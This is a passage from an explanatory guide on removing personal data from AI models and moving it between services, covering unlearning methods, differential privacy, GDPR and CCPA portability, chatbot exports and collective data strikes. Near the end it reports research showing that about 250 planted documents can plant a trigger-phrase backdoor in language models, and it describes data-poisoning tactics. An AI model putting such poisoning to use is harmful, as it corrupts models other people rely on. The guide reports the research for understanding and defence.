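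Even full retraining does not guarantee privacy. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a retrained model may still give the same answer if the information appears elsewhere in the data. If the developer removes the forum page Katrin named but keeps three sites that copied her answer, including the remark about the hospital laboratory, the new model is still trained on that remark.

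### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), which gives the same guarantee as retraining the whole model but takes less computation. The developer splits the data into parts, or *shards*, and trains a separate sub-model on each. The system runs every sub-model on each question and combines their results, for example by majority vote. If someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model trained on it.

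The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S shards of equal size, a randomly placed record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. All of k records miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

> S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards, one request costs 5% of the original training.

| Requests handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the original training |
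|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Handling the fifty requests one at a time would take as much computation as two and a half full trainings (50 × 5%). A company using this method would want to process requests in batches, which the GDPR's one-month deadline allows to some extent.

Slicing reduces retraining further. The developer feeds each shard to its sub-model in slices and saves a copy of the sub-model before adding each one. If Katrin's post is in the fortieth of fifty slices, retraining can start from the copy saved just before that slice was added. The developer has to store all those copies.

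Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about two points, but sharding would not speed up deletions from that earlier data.

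Developers of large language models don't train this way because each sub-model would see only a twentieth of the data, and language is closer to the hard case than to shopping records. The company would also have to run twenty models for every answer. It would have to split the data before training, so the method can't help with an existing model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the methods, calls the approach rarely practical at this scale because of the special training arrangements and storage it requires.

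The number of requests would make sharding impractical anyway. To handle a thousand requests a month while retraining only about 5% of its shards, a company would need about 20,000 shards, each far too small to train a useful language model. And if other sites have copied Katrin's answer, the copies may be in several shards.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), a language model made of parts called *experts*, takes a related but more promising approach. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data, and the combined model can run with or without that expert, with no further training. This suits an organisation that wants to withdraw a whole collection. Katrin's forum could withdraw its archive from such a model, but removing only her posts would still require retraining the forum's expert.

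Many ordinary models also consist of experts, but switching off one expert would not remove Katrin's post from them. According to *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the material to forget activates several experts at once in the widely used DeepSeek and Qwen models. Their developers trained the experts together on mixed data and did not assign her post to any one of them.

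### Adjusting the weights

Most research on large language models now concerns *approximate unlearning*, which takes the finished model and trains it briefly in the opposite direction. The developer needs the texts to remove, called the *forget set*, and usually a sample of other texts, the *retain set*, to protect the model's remaining abilities. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, changes the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

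> −L(forget set) + λ × L(retain set)

L is the loss. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the program raises the loss on Katrin's post, and λ sets how strongly it keeps the loss low on everything else.

Gradient ascent has a weakness: the loss has no upper limit. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, 1% gives 4.6, and 0.01% gives 9.2. The program can always raise the loss by making the text even less likely, so it keeps changing the model long after the model has stopped reproducing the post. Lizzo and Heck describe the method as notoriously unstable at scale and often damaging to unrelated abilities.

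*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, limits the push. It replaces the first term with this one:

> (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model now assigns to the text to be forgotten, p₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β is a setting. As p falls towards zero, so does the term, which leaves little to gain from lowering p further. With β at 1, the push drops to about 18% of its starting strength when the text is ten times less likely than it was originally, and to 2% when it is a hundred times less likely. With β close to zero, the method behaves like gradient ascent.

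Other methods scramble the model's internal signals when it reads the text, replace a fact with a different one, or train the model to say it doesn't know. All of these take a small fraction of the computing needed for retraining.

The developer needs Katrin's post to train a model away from it. If the developer has already deleted the post from its dataset, as she asked, it can't do this unless she sends the text again. A request that covers both the dataset and the model should ask the developer to deal with the model first, or include a copy of the post.

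### Blocking answers

A company can install an output filter in a day and remove it as easily, because the filter doesn't change the model's weights. If a chatbot wrongly calls someone a criminal, blocking that statement at once helps them more than a cleaner model in six months. But a filter catches only what it was set to look for. Blocking "nordlicht77" will not stop an answer about "a laboratory worker in Freiburg who fixes date problems in Python", and blocking Katrin's legal name will also block answers about everyone who shares it. The Harry Potter results also show that commercial safeguards can fail against a determined user.

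### Testing whether a model has forgotten

TOFU, one of the best-known unlearning tests, compares the adjusted model with one that never saw the data. It uses profiles of fictional authors, so the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers train a model on the profiles, have it unlearn some of them, and train a second model without those profiles. They then compare how the two models rate true and false answers about the removed authors. If the ratings are similar, the unlearning has worked by this measure.

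MUSE uses books and news articles and has six criteria, including whether the model still recites passages, whether it can still answer questions about their content, and whether a membership inference test can still detect that it was trained on them.

An unlearning method that does well on one measure can do badly on another. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, describes a method that suppressed the forgotten answers strongly but scored badly on privacy because it had moved too far from the retrained model. If a model rates Katrin's sentence as far less likely than any ordinary sentence about a night shift, that is a sign that somebody asked for its removal. The method's ranking depended on whether the researchers counted privacy.

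TOFU and MUSE are also limited because the model learns the material in a brief extra training stage just before it has to forget it, whereas real web data is learned during the main training. Wei and colleagues tested that harder case on their largest model, trying to remove half of a set of texts it had seen 256 times while keeping the other half. All three methods failed. They weakened the model's memory of the targeted texts but also damaged its memory of the texts meant to stay, so they had erased knowledge of that general kind instead of the chosen records. Removing one person's unusual biography this way would also damage what the model knows about people with similar biographies.

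Material removed by unlearning can also come back. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.7312 to 0.7298, a compressed version that keeps two decimals stores 0.73 in both cases, and the change is lost. A little further training, even on harmless material, can have a similar effect. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments on images and text, calls this "shallow" forgetting. One of its image experiments gave models a chance to relearn the data they had supposedly lost. All but one of the unlearning methods produced a model that behaved very differently from one retrained without the data.

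The review also gives the first mathematical limits on how much a model can recover after a slight change to its weights. They apply to certified unlearning, which adds random noise while training further on the remaining data and comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees for large language models among the open problems.

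Repeated requests cause a third kind of failure. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Removing a whole set of texts at once did little harm. When similar requests arrived one after another, the model lost much of its accuracy after only 25 of them, including on material it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this partly to overlap between requests. Many people's records share phrases such as "my name is", and each removal makes the model less likely to produce those common words.

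The paper's own method skips text that earlier requests have already covered, chooses a gentler or harsher procedure for each request, and changes only the most relevant layers of the model. It kept models working through 300 requests, while earlier studies typically tried fewer than ten. This is progress, but the requests were synthetic and the largest model had 14 billion weights. Some data brokers already receive thousands of deletion requests a year, and the company behind a popular chatbot could receive many more.

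### What a deletion claim should contain

A company that says it has "unlearned" Katrin's post might have done any of the things described so far. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers overuse the word and should apply it only when the developer names an exact set of training records and the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without them. Making a model refuse a question, overwriting a fact or filtering answers may be useful, but these methods have different aims and should be called something else. If refusals count as unlearning, a model can score well by refusing everything, even though a properly retrained model would often give a partly correct answer.

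If retraining a huge model just for comparison is too expensive, a developer can use the best available substitute, such as a version of the model saved before training on the data, and disclose what it used. A developer with no substitute should claim only that the model no longer gives certain answers.

The strict definition is sound as a rule for researchers, but it doesn't quite match what Katrin wants. Her twelve lines of Python may have made the model slightly better at handling dates, and the definition requires removing that improvement even though it reveals nothing about her. The definition also doesn't go far enough, because a model retrained without her forum page can still mention the laboratory if it learned the fact from a copy. For a privacy request, the forget set has to include every copy the developer can find, and the developer also has to test the model's output about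 her.

The table combines what Yoon and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues in their survey, would want a developer to report about her post.

| Part of the claim | For Katrin's post |
|---|---|
| The exact records removed | The forum page and the copies found on other sites |
| A model to compare with | One retrained without those records, or a stated substitute |
| How close the two models are | Her sentences are about as likely in one as in the other |
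| Effects on other abilities | Both models answer other questions about dates and laboratories equally well |
| Whether the data come back | The developer repeats the tests after compressing the model and training it further |
| Controls | The developer tries the same prompts for sentences that neither model has seen |
| What the tests did not cover | Older versions, copies held by customers, and stores outside the model |

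The last row matters for chatbots that keep notes about their users. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted made-up secrets in chat histories and then deleted the original messages. The system had already summarized the chats, and the researchers could still extract about a fifth of the secrets from whichever store leaked most. Regenerating the summaries after the deletion cut this to about a tenth, and clearing both stores cut it to zero. None of this involved the model's weights. If Katrin deletes her chats and the chatbot still mentions her migraines, the most likely explanation is a leftover note, which the company can erase in seconds.

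### Limiting what a model learns

The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that training on more data overall and placing sensitive material early in training are simple ways to limit the problem in advance. Neither guarantees protection for any individual.

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. The usual method caps each record's effect on a training step and adds random noise to the step. The guarantee compares two training runs that differ in a single record. For any possible result, the chance of getting it with the record is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus a tiny allowance δ, and the same holds the other way round. If ε is 0.1, the two chances differ by no more than about 11%. If ε is 2, one can be about seven times the other, so a developer that advertises differential privacy should also state its ε.

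*VaultGemma* (2025) presents the largest model with published weights at the time to be trained from the start with differential privacy. Tests detected no memorised text, exact or approximate. The model was less capable than models trained without differential privacy, which probably explains why the method hasn't become standard.

Differential privacy also doesn't carry out a later deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues note that each record must still have some effect for the model to learn anything, while deletion requires the effect to be zero. The guarantee covers a unit that the developer chooses, such as one stretch of text, so if fifty sites copied Katrin's answer, the fifty copies together get much weaker protection than one. Still, someone whose post appears once in such a model's training data has a better assurance than any of the unlearning methods offers, and doesn't have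 to ask for it.

Katrin can add faint noise to her photographs before publishing them, which is meant to keep a model trained on them from learning much that is useful. Zhang and colleagues review tools that do this, which are often fragile. Ordinary steps in preparing training data, such as cropping or altering the pictures, can undo the effect, and in the review's experiments models recovered much of what the noise was supposed to hide. The password suggested earlier for the photo page protects the pictures better.

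## Taking a copy of the data and moving it elsewhere

The right to portability lets Katrin take a copy of her data or pass one to a competing service. It requires no change to any model, and large companies mostly comply without objecting. But the right covers little of what AI developers gather from the open web, and using it doesn't delete the company's own copy.

### What Article 20 covers

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 20* lists the conditions for the right to data portability. The data must be about Katrin, and she must have provided them to the company. The company must process them by automated means, which excludes paper files. The legal basis for the processing must be her consent, including explicit consent for health data, or a contract with her.

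The data a person has "provided" include data that a service observes while they use it, according to the *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the EDPB later replaced. *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this one of the most controversial parts of the draft, but the regulators kept it and added activity logs and search history as examples. Data that a company infers, such as a credit score, fall outside the right.

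The guidelines are older than today's chatbots, so some of the answers below are inferences from them.

| What a company holds about Katrin in Freiburg | Portable under Article 20? |
|---|---|
| Messages and files she sent to the chatbot | Yes, if the company stores them under its contract with her |
| Times of her chats and her ratings of answers | Yes, on the same condition |
| The chatbot's answers | Unclear, because the company's system wrote them in response to her |
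| A stored "memory" that repeats what she said about her migraines | Probably |
| A stored guess that she is unhappy at work | No, but she can ask for it under the right of access |
| A copy of her chats used for training | Not if the training rests on legitimate interest |
| Her forum post in a scraper's dataset | No |

A scraped forum post fails two of the conditions for portability under Article 20 of the GDPR. Its author gave it to the forum, not to the scraper, and the scraper almost certainly relies on legitimate interest rather than consent or a contract. Most web data used for training is therefore outside Article 20, even if people can identify their own posts in it.

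The copy has to come in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". Under the guidelines, a company can't supply an email inbox as PDF files, for example, because other programs couldn't easily reuse them. JSON, a text format that labels every item, would do. Katrin can also have the data sent straight to another company "where technically feasible". The GDPR's preamble says that companies need not build compatible systems, and the receiving company need not accept the data.

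Under Article 20(3), a portability request does not affect the right to erasure, so in practice the old company keeps all of Katrin's data until she separately asks it to delete them. She should ask both the chatbot company and the forum for copies before she asks for deletion, because once the forum has anonymised her post, she can no longer claim a copy of the code that remains.

Her letter to the chatbot company could read:

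> I request my personal data under Article 20 of the GDPR, in JSON or a similar format. Please include my messages, uploaded files, ratings, settings and records of my use of your service. Please send the data directly to the company named below, or explain why you cannot. Under Article 15, please also send me anything you have inferred about me, including stored "memories".

### California's format rule and Utah's law on social media

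The CCPA treats portability as part of the right to know, not as a separate right. When a person makes a request to know, the business must supply the specific pieces of information it obtained from them in a format the average consumer can easily understand. To the extent technically feasible, the format must also be structured, commonly used and machine-readable, so that the person can send the data to another company without hindrance.

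This is better for Katrin in Fresno than Article 20 in one respect, because the business's reason for holding the data doesn't matter. If the chatbot company has a copy of her chats in a training dataset, and the copy still counts as her personal information, the rule applies to that copy too. California's attorney general also concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business has drawn about a person. However, the format rule covers only information obtained from her, so the business could probably send the inferences in a less convenient form. The CCPA also doesn't let her require one company to send her data directly to another.

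Utah has gone further for social media. Its Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their data, including their network of contacts, and to open an interface through which other services can receive it. According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the law has been controversial and hard to implement, and legislators in several other states have proposed similar ones. The Initiative is a non-profit that builds data transfer tools, and its founding partners include Apple, Google and Meta. Katrin would have to live in Utah to benefit, and it is not clear that a social media law would cover a chatbot.

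### The largest platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act, or DMA, puts extra duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". The services covered include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube and Google Search. Article 6(9) gives their users free portability of the data they provided or generated by using the service. It differs from Article 20 of the GDPR in three ways that matter here:

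- The platform has to offer continuous, real-time access, and a single archive is not enough.
- The user can authorise another company to collect the data for her.
- The right does not depend on consent or a contract.

Katrin in Freiburg could therefore let a small company's assistant read her YouTube history as it grows. Google and TikTok have built interfaces for this kind of access. The company would also keep learning which videos she watches about migraines until she withdrew the permission or it expired.

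In its first review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), due by May 2026, the European Commission listed portability tools among the changes the law had brought about. Tech Policy Press reports that many of those consulted wanted the law to cover AI, but the Commission chose to enforce the existing rules instead of widening them. Users who want to move a chatbot history therefore still have to rely on Article 20 of the GDPR rather than the DMA.

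EU regulators are still settling how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. A joint draft by the European Commission and EDPB (2025) covers, among other things, how a platform can open up data without breaching data protection law. Under the draft's chapter on app stores, a gatekeeper that could comply with another law in several ways must choose the one that does least damage to the DMA's aims. If the same approach applied to portability, a platform could not use the GDPR to justify choosing the most obstructive security check available. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group that is often critical of such regulation, objects that the draft treats the privacy risks of portability less seriously than those of sharing search data. The consultation drew more than 100 responses, and Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between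 DMA and GDPR* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who expected the final version by the end of the year.

### Tests of whether portability works

Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson ran the first large test of the portability right soon after the GDPR took effect, sending 230 requests to a wide range of organisations. They published the results in 2019. About three quarters of the requests succeeded. The file formats varied widely, and some did not meet the legal standard. Some organisations also confused portability with other rights.

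In a 2021 study of 182 online services, a team led by Emmanuel Syrmoudis examined whether a person could export data from one service and import it into another. The most popular services exported more data, offered more ways to import it and checked identity more carefully than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because economic theory predicts that a dominant company will give away as little as it can. They suggested that the big services could share data generously without losing many users as long as nobody had built a way to move data directly between companies.

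In a 2024 study, Arthur Borem and colleagues asked 33 people to explore their own data exports from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. Many wanted to know how the company used their data, but the files often didn't include this. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible because the logs record what a person did, not what the company then did with the data. Borem and Dusseault (2026), in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, still list poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services as the main barriers.

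Direct transfer of data from one service to another, the part of Article 20 that could threaten a dominant company, remains rare. The Data Transfer Initiative, which some of the largest platforms helped to found, describes it as "a work in progress, with few exceptions", and doubts that companies can still plausibly use technical feasibility as an excuse.

### Exporting a Facebook account

Suppose Jonas, the friend who mentioned Katrin's migraines on Facebook, wants to take his account data elsewhere. In the settings, he chooses the kinds of data, the period, and the format. He can read HTML files in a browser, while JSON files are meant for other programs. Facebook notifies him when the archive is ready, which can take minutes to days depending on its size. He then has only a few days to download it.

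The archive contains his posts, photographs, comments and messages, his friends' names but not their email addresses, and records such as the advertisements he clicked on. It generally leaves out what other people wrote under his posts, so it keeps only his side of a discussion. For years the JSON files, though perhaps machine-readable in the legal sense, also garbled accented letters, turning "Müller" into "MÃ¼ller", and programmers wrote small scripts to repair them.

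Little of this can be loaded into another social network. A list of names isn't enough to identify which accounts a new service should connect him with. Photographs are the easiest to move. Meta's tool for copying them directly to Google Photos and a few other services is one of the rare working examples of direct transfer.

### Exporting a ChatGPT history

ChatGPT users can get their data in two ways, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. They can press the export button under "Data controls" in the settings, or file a request through the company's privacy portal, which also works for people who can no longer log in. The export can take up to seven days. A link requested through the settings then expires after 24 hours and opens only for the account that requested it. These restrictions are sensible because the file may contain sensitive information, such as medical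 concerns, but a user who misses the 24-hour window may have to request another export.

The download is a ZIP file containing the conversations in JSON, a viewer for searching them in a browser, and other files in formats such as CSV, which spreadsheets can open. Epoch AI, a research group with an online tool that analyses exported chats, notes that large accounts get several numbered conversation files, and that the archive also holds images, audio and billing records. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, one file lists the conversations the user has shared by link. That file is worth opening first, because a forgotten link may still let strangers read a chat.

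Several things are missing, or may be:

- OpenAI promises the chat history and "other relevant account data" but does not mention stored memories, so the user should look for them and copy them separately if necessary.
- Nothing in the description suggests that the archive shows which chats OpenAI has copied into a training dataset. That needs an access request.
- Users of Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces can't export anything themselves and have to ask whoever runs the workspace.

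If Katrin had asked about her landlord from an account that her hospital pays for, the hospital would control the export, and she would have to ask it for those chats. OpenAI also warns people to export a personal workspace before merging it into a managed one, because afterwards they may be unable to open an earlier export link or request another copy.

### Moving chats to another assistant

Even moving a history between two ChatGPT accounts doesn't work very well. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that the user can upload the conversation file to a new chat, where the model can use it. But the old conversations don't reappear as separate chats, and memories, custom instructions and other settings don't transfer.

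Competitors have a stronger reason to make this easy, since an import tool brings them customers. Two of them published instructions in 2026.

| | What moves | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to another ChatGPT account | The conversation file, as reference material in one new chat | Large files may have to be split |
| ChatGPT or Claude to Gemini | Whole chats, which the user can continue, and memories as pasted text | ZIP files of up to 5 GB, at most five a day, and up to a day's wait |
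| Another assistant to Claude | Memories as pasted text | Anthropic calls the feature experimental, and Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work |

Users have to move memories between assistants by hand. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about the user. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google's tool works the same way. Because the old assistant writes the list itself, it may leave things out or make them up. Anthropic's prompt asks it to confirm that the list is complete, but this adds little because the confirmation comes from the same model. Copying the memories from the settings is safer where a service shows them there, as Claude does.

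According to the April 2026 version of Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import feature was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Katrin in Freiburg therefore could not use it, even though she has the stronger legal right to her data. Article 20 doesn't help her here, because it binds the company that releases the data, not the one that receives them.

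She could use it in Fresno, but Google keeps imported chats in the user's activity record and uses that data to improve its services, including by training its models. If she had opted out of training with her old provider, the import could make two years of conversations available for training anyway. Before uploading the file, she should check the "Keep Activity" setting and remove the chats about her migraines. Google lets users delete individual imported chats or a whole import later, but not the copies its human reviewers have seen.

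Common formats would make moving data easier. The Data Transfer Initiative has written one for chatbot conversations that covers the messages and related information. Its *AI & Data Portability* argues that people should also be able to move the personal data a service uses to customise its answers. It would exclude training data and model weights, and the GDPR's own limits on portability have roughly the same effect.

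In Interoperable Context, a letter from December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion commit to shared standards that let customers move documents, instructions and "skills" from one AI agent to another. They make an exception for conversation histories and memories, which they think users and platforms may reasonably expect to stay private within one platform. The promise is useful to a business with a library of documents, but the exception covers nearly everything Katrin would want to move. She can still get her messages under Article 20, whatever the platform expects, but the exception makes a convenient way of using them elsewhere less likely. Privacy is also an odd reason to withhold conversations from the person who had them, although it is a good reason to be careful about who else gets them.

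### Other people in the export

Katrin's chats contain her landlord's name, his emails and her opinion of him. Jonas's Facebook archive contains years of private messages from Katrin. Under Article 20(4) of the GDPR, portability must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, and the CCPA has a similar clause.

A company can't refuse a request just because the data identifies other people. The regulators' guidelines give the example of telephone records, which show who called whom. A customer should still get these records, as long as she uses them for her own purposes. On the same reasoning, the chatbot company should give Katrin the emails from her landlord that she pasted into the chat.

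The risk comes from the company that receives the data next. The GDPR's exemption for personal and household activity covers Katrin and Jonas as long as they keep the files to themselves. If Jonas uploads his archive to an assistant so that it can personalize its answers, the assistant's provider becomes responsible for Katrin's messages. The guidelines do not allow a receiving company to use other people's data for its own purposes, such as marketing to them, and training a model on Katrin's messages would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But she doesn't know about the upload, so she can't object. Jonas could avoid the problem by deleting the message folder before he uploads the archive, which takes a few seconds. The guidelines recommend that companies build tools to let users leave out other people's data.

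Some people now skip the export and give an AI agent the passwords to their accounts. The Data Transfer Initiative calls this "wildly insecure" and mentions OpenClaw, an agent that people have allowed to read their local files and log in to their online services. An agent with Jonas's password can read everything Katrin has sent him and any new messages she sends, whereas an exported archive ends on a fixed date and can be edited. The Initiative points to a safer tool from the company Fabric, which converts a downloaded ChatGPT or Instagram archive into notes on the user's own computer. The agent reads the notes and doesn't need access to the accounts. The agent's provider may still receive whatever the notes contain, so Jonas would have to remove anything about Katrin first.

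## What happens when many users withhold or pool their data

If Katrin deletes her chats, the company that trained on them will hardly notice. If she exports them and gives them to a rival, the rival's model will hardly improve. A large group might have more influence. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, use the term for the power people have because companies' technologies depend on the data they produce. A group can use this power by harming a company's technology, by helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either. The paper describes three tactics:

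- In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete their data.
- In *conscious data contribution*, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.
- In *data poisoning*, they supply misleading data, for instance by playing music they dislike.

Users can exercise their rights to erasure and objection as part of a data strike, and their right to portability to make a data contribution. Data poisoning requires no privacy right, but it relies on deception, makes the service worse for other people and may break computer misuse laws.

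Users have tried strikes without using privacy law. Stack Overflow restored answers that its users had deleted. In June 2023 thousands of Reddit communities hid their posts from readers, mainly to protest the company's plan to charge outside services for access to its data (Meyer, 2023). Reddit still had the posts, and it kept the charges. In February 2024 it agreed to let Google train on its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year.

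### A strike against a film recommender

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated what would happen if strikers could actually remove their data. They used two public sets of film ratings from MovieLens, one with a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings. They removed the strikers' ratings, trained a recommender on the rest, and tested how many of the films people had rated four stars or more appeared at the top of their recommendations.

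With the full smaller dataset, the recommender found 77.4% of these films. When 30% of users went on strike, deleting their ratings but still using the service, it found 76.7%. When the same share boycotted the company, deleting their ratings and leaving the service, the figure dropped to 53.9%, mostly because a company gets no value from recommending films to people who have left. A boycott therefore hurts the company far more than a strike, but its participants also give up more because they lose the service.

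The strike lowered the personalised recommender's score by only 0.7 points, but that was half of what personalisation had added. An unpersonalised list that ranks films by average rating scored 1.4 points below the recommender's score without the strike. With 37.5% of users on strike, the recommender did no better than an algorithm from 1999.

Strikes worked less well against the larger dataset, especially on people who hadn't joined.

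| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, users not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike to worsen the remaining users' recommendations as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller one. Most of the decline in quality in the right-hand column came from the strikers' own recommendations, which were no longer personalized.

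Strikes by groups with unusual tastes were more effective. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the results for the other women fell by 0.38%, compared with 0.09% for everyone else. A strike by horror fans affected other horror fans about seven times as much as it affected other people. Organisers would have to persuade people to join a strike that mainly hurts others like them.

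### Giving the data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one with almost no data. Some of the large company's users then gave copies of their data to the small company. The researchers tried this on four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images Pinterest users would choose, sorting photographs into ten classes and spotting toxic comments on Wikipedia. They scored the small company's progress as follows:

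> (small company's result − baseline) / (large company's result − baseline)

The baseline is roughly how well a company could do with very little data. The score is the small company's gain over the baseline divided by the large company's gain. For example, if the baseline is 50% accuracy and the large company gets 100% while the small company gets 70%, the score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The table shows what share of users had to contribute.

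| Task | To close half the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Photographs | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When the contributors also deleted their data from the large company, the score rose by at most 0.05 with 30% taking part. Each extra batch of data improves a model less than the one before. The large company already has so much data that losing some hardly affects its model, while the first contributions improve the small company's model a lot. The contributors can also keep using the large company's service.

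These results are encouraging, but the score makes some of them look better than they are. On the comments task, the baseline model already ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 90% of the time, and the small company needed to reach only 96% to close 80% of the gap. On the two recommendation tasks, newcomers who had given the small company no data got no benefit from other people's data. Also, 20% of users would be 100 million people for a service with 500 million users.

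### Why a language model is harder to starve

A film recommender needs a user's ratings to recommend films to them, but a chatbot can answer a user's questions about Python just as well if they have deleted everything they ever wrote. Most of the damage to the larger recommender came from worse recommendations for the strikers themselves, and a strike against a language model would not have that effect.

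Both sets of simulations also assume that the company deletes the data and then retrains its model without it. But a developer that deletes a person's chats usually keeps the model it has already trained on them, which Vincent and colleagues call "data laundering" in their framework. Vincent and Hecht could test only models that were cheap to retrain many times, and thought that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, might always be too expensive to study this way.

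Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that, when data is the limiting factor, a language model's loss is roughly proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training text. If users withdrew 30% of the text, the loss would rise by about 3.4%, since 0.7^(−0.095) ≈ 1.034. If they withdrew 1%, it would rise by about 0.1%. The formula comes from much smaller models than today's and describes an average over all kinds of text. People who wrote most of the available text in a small language, or on an obscure piece of software, could do more damage to a model's performance in that area by withdrawing it.

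An unplanned drop in public data provides similar evidence. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, programmers began asking it questions they would once have posted publicly. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites. Coding models have still improved enormously since then, and AI developers had other sources of data, including their own users' coding sessions and paid experts. If a company can replace public answers this easily, Katrin probably has more influence through the training switch on her chatbot account than through her forum posts.

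### Small groups that alter their data

Groups can do more with fewer people if they coordinate changes to their data. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a formal theory of this, which they called *algorithmic collective action*. They tested it on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. Adding a hidden pattern to a very small share of the CVs was enough to make a model trained on them link that pattern to a skill the group had chosen.

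*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulates fans of a little-known artist who put one of the artist's songs at carefully chosen places in their own playlists. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as similarly rare songs. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed, and the playlists remained pleasant to listen to. A single playlist has little effect, so the fans have to cooperate, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work.

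Similar methods can work on language models. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model respond with gibberish to a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion weights. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The effect of a data strike, by contrast, depends on the share of the data that people withdraw.

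None of this gives Katrin a good way to protect her privacy. Planting a signal can promote a song or break a model, but it can't make a developer delete information about her migraines. Sabotage would also harm other users and could expose her to prosecution. Any advantage from altering data may not last either. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that people can't revise altered data once a company has scraped it, so the company can wait for a newer kind of model that resists the alteration, or train against the tool that made it.

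Users' collective action can sometimes even benefit the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) simulated readers on the book site Goodreads who deliberately gave more ratings to books by marginalised authors. When the recommender was designed to maximise engagement, the campaign left the platform better off because it produced more activity.

### The Reddit data pool

In April 2024, Vana, a start-up that grew out of a class project at MIT, launched the Reddit Data DAO, the best-known attempt to turn privacy rights into bargaining power. A DAO, or *decentralised autonomous organisation*, is a group whose members make decisions by voting, usually with tokens recorded on a blockchain. Reddit users requested an export of their account data, which many people have a right to under privacy law, and uploaded it to the pool. In return they received tokens, with more for people who contributed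 more data or had more "karma", Reddit's score for popular posts.

According to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*, the DAO's members could vote to sell their data to AI companies, start their own version of Reddit or demand that Reddit pay them directly. Vana's chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, compared a data DAO to "a labor union for data".

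The Reddit data DAO recruited well for a project of its kind. In The Cryptonomist's interview *Reddit data DAO and everything to know about Gen AI model training* (2024), Kazlauskas said that 140,000 people with verified accounts had signed up in the first week. More than a million had tried, but the pool turned most of them away to keep its data useful, as many had accounts that were too new or held too little data.

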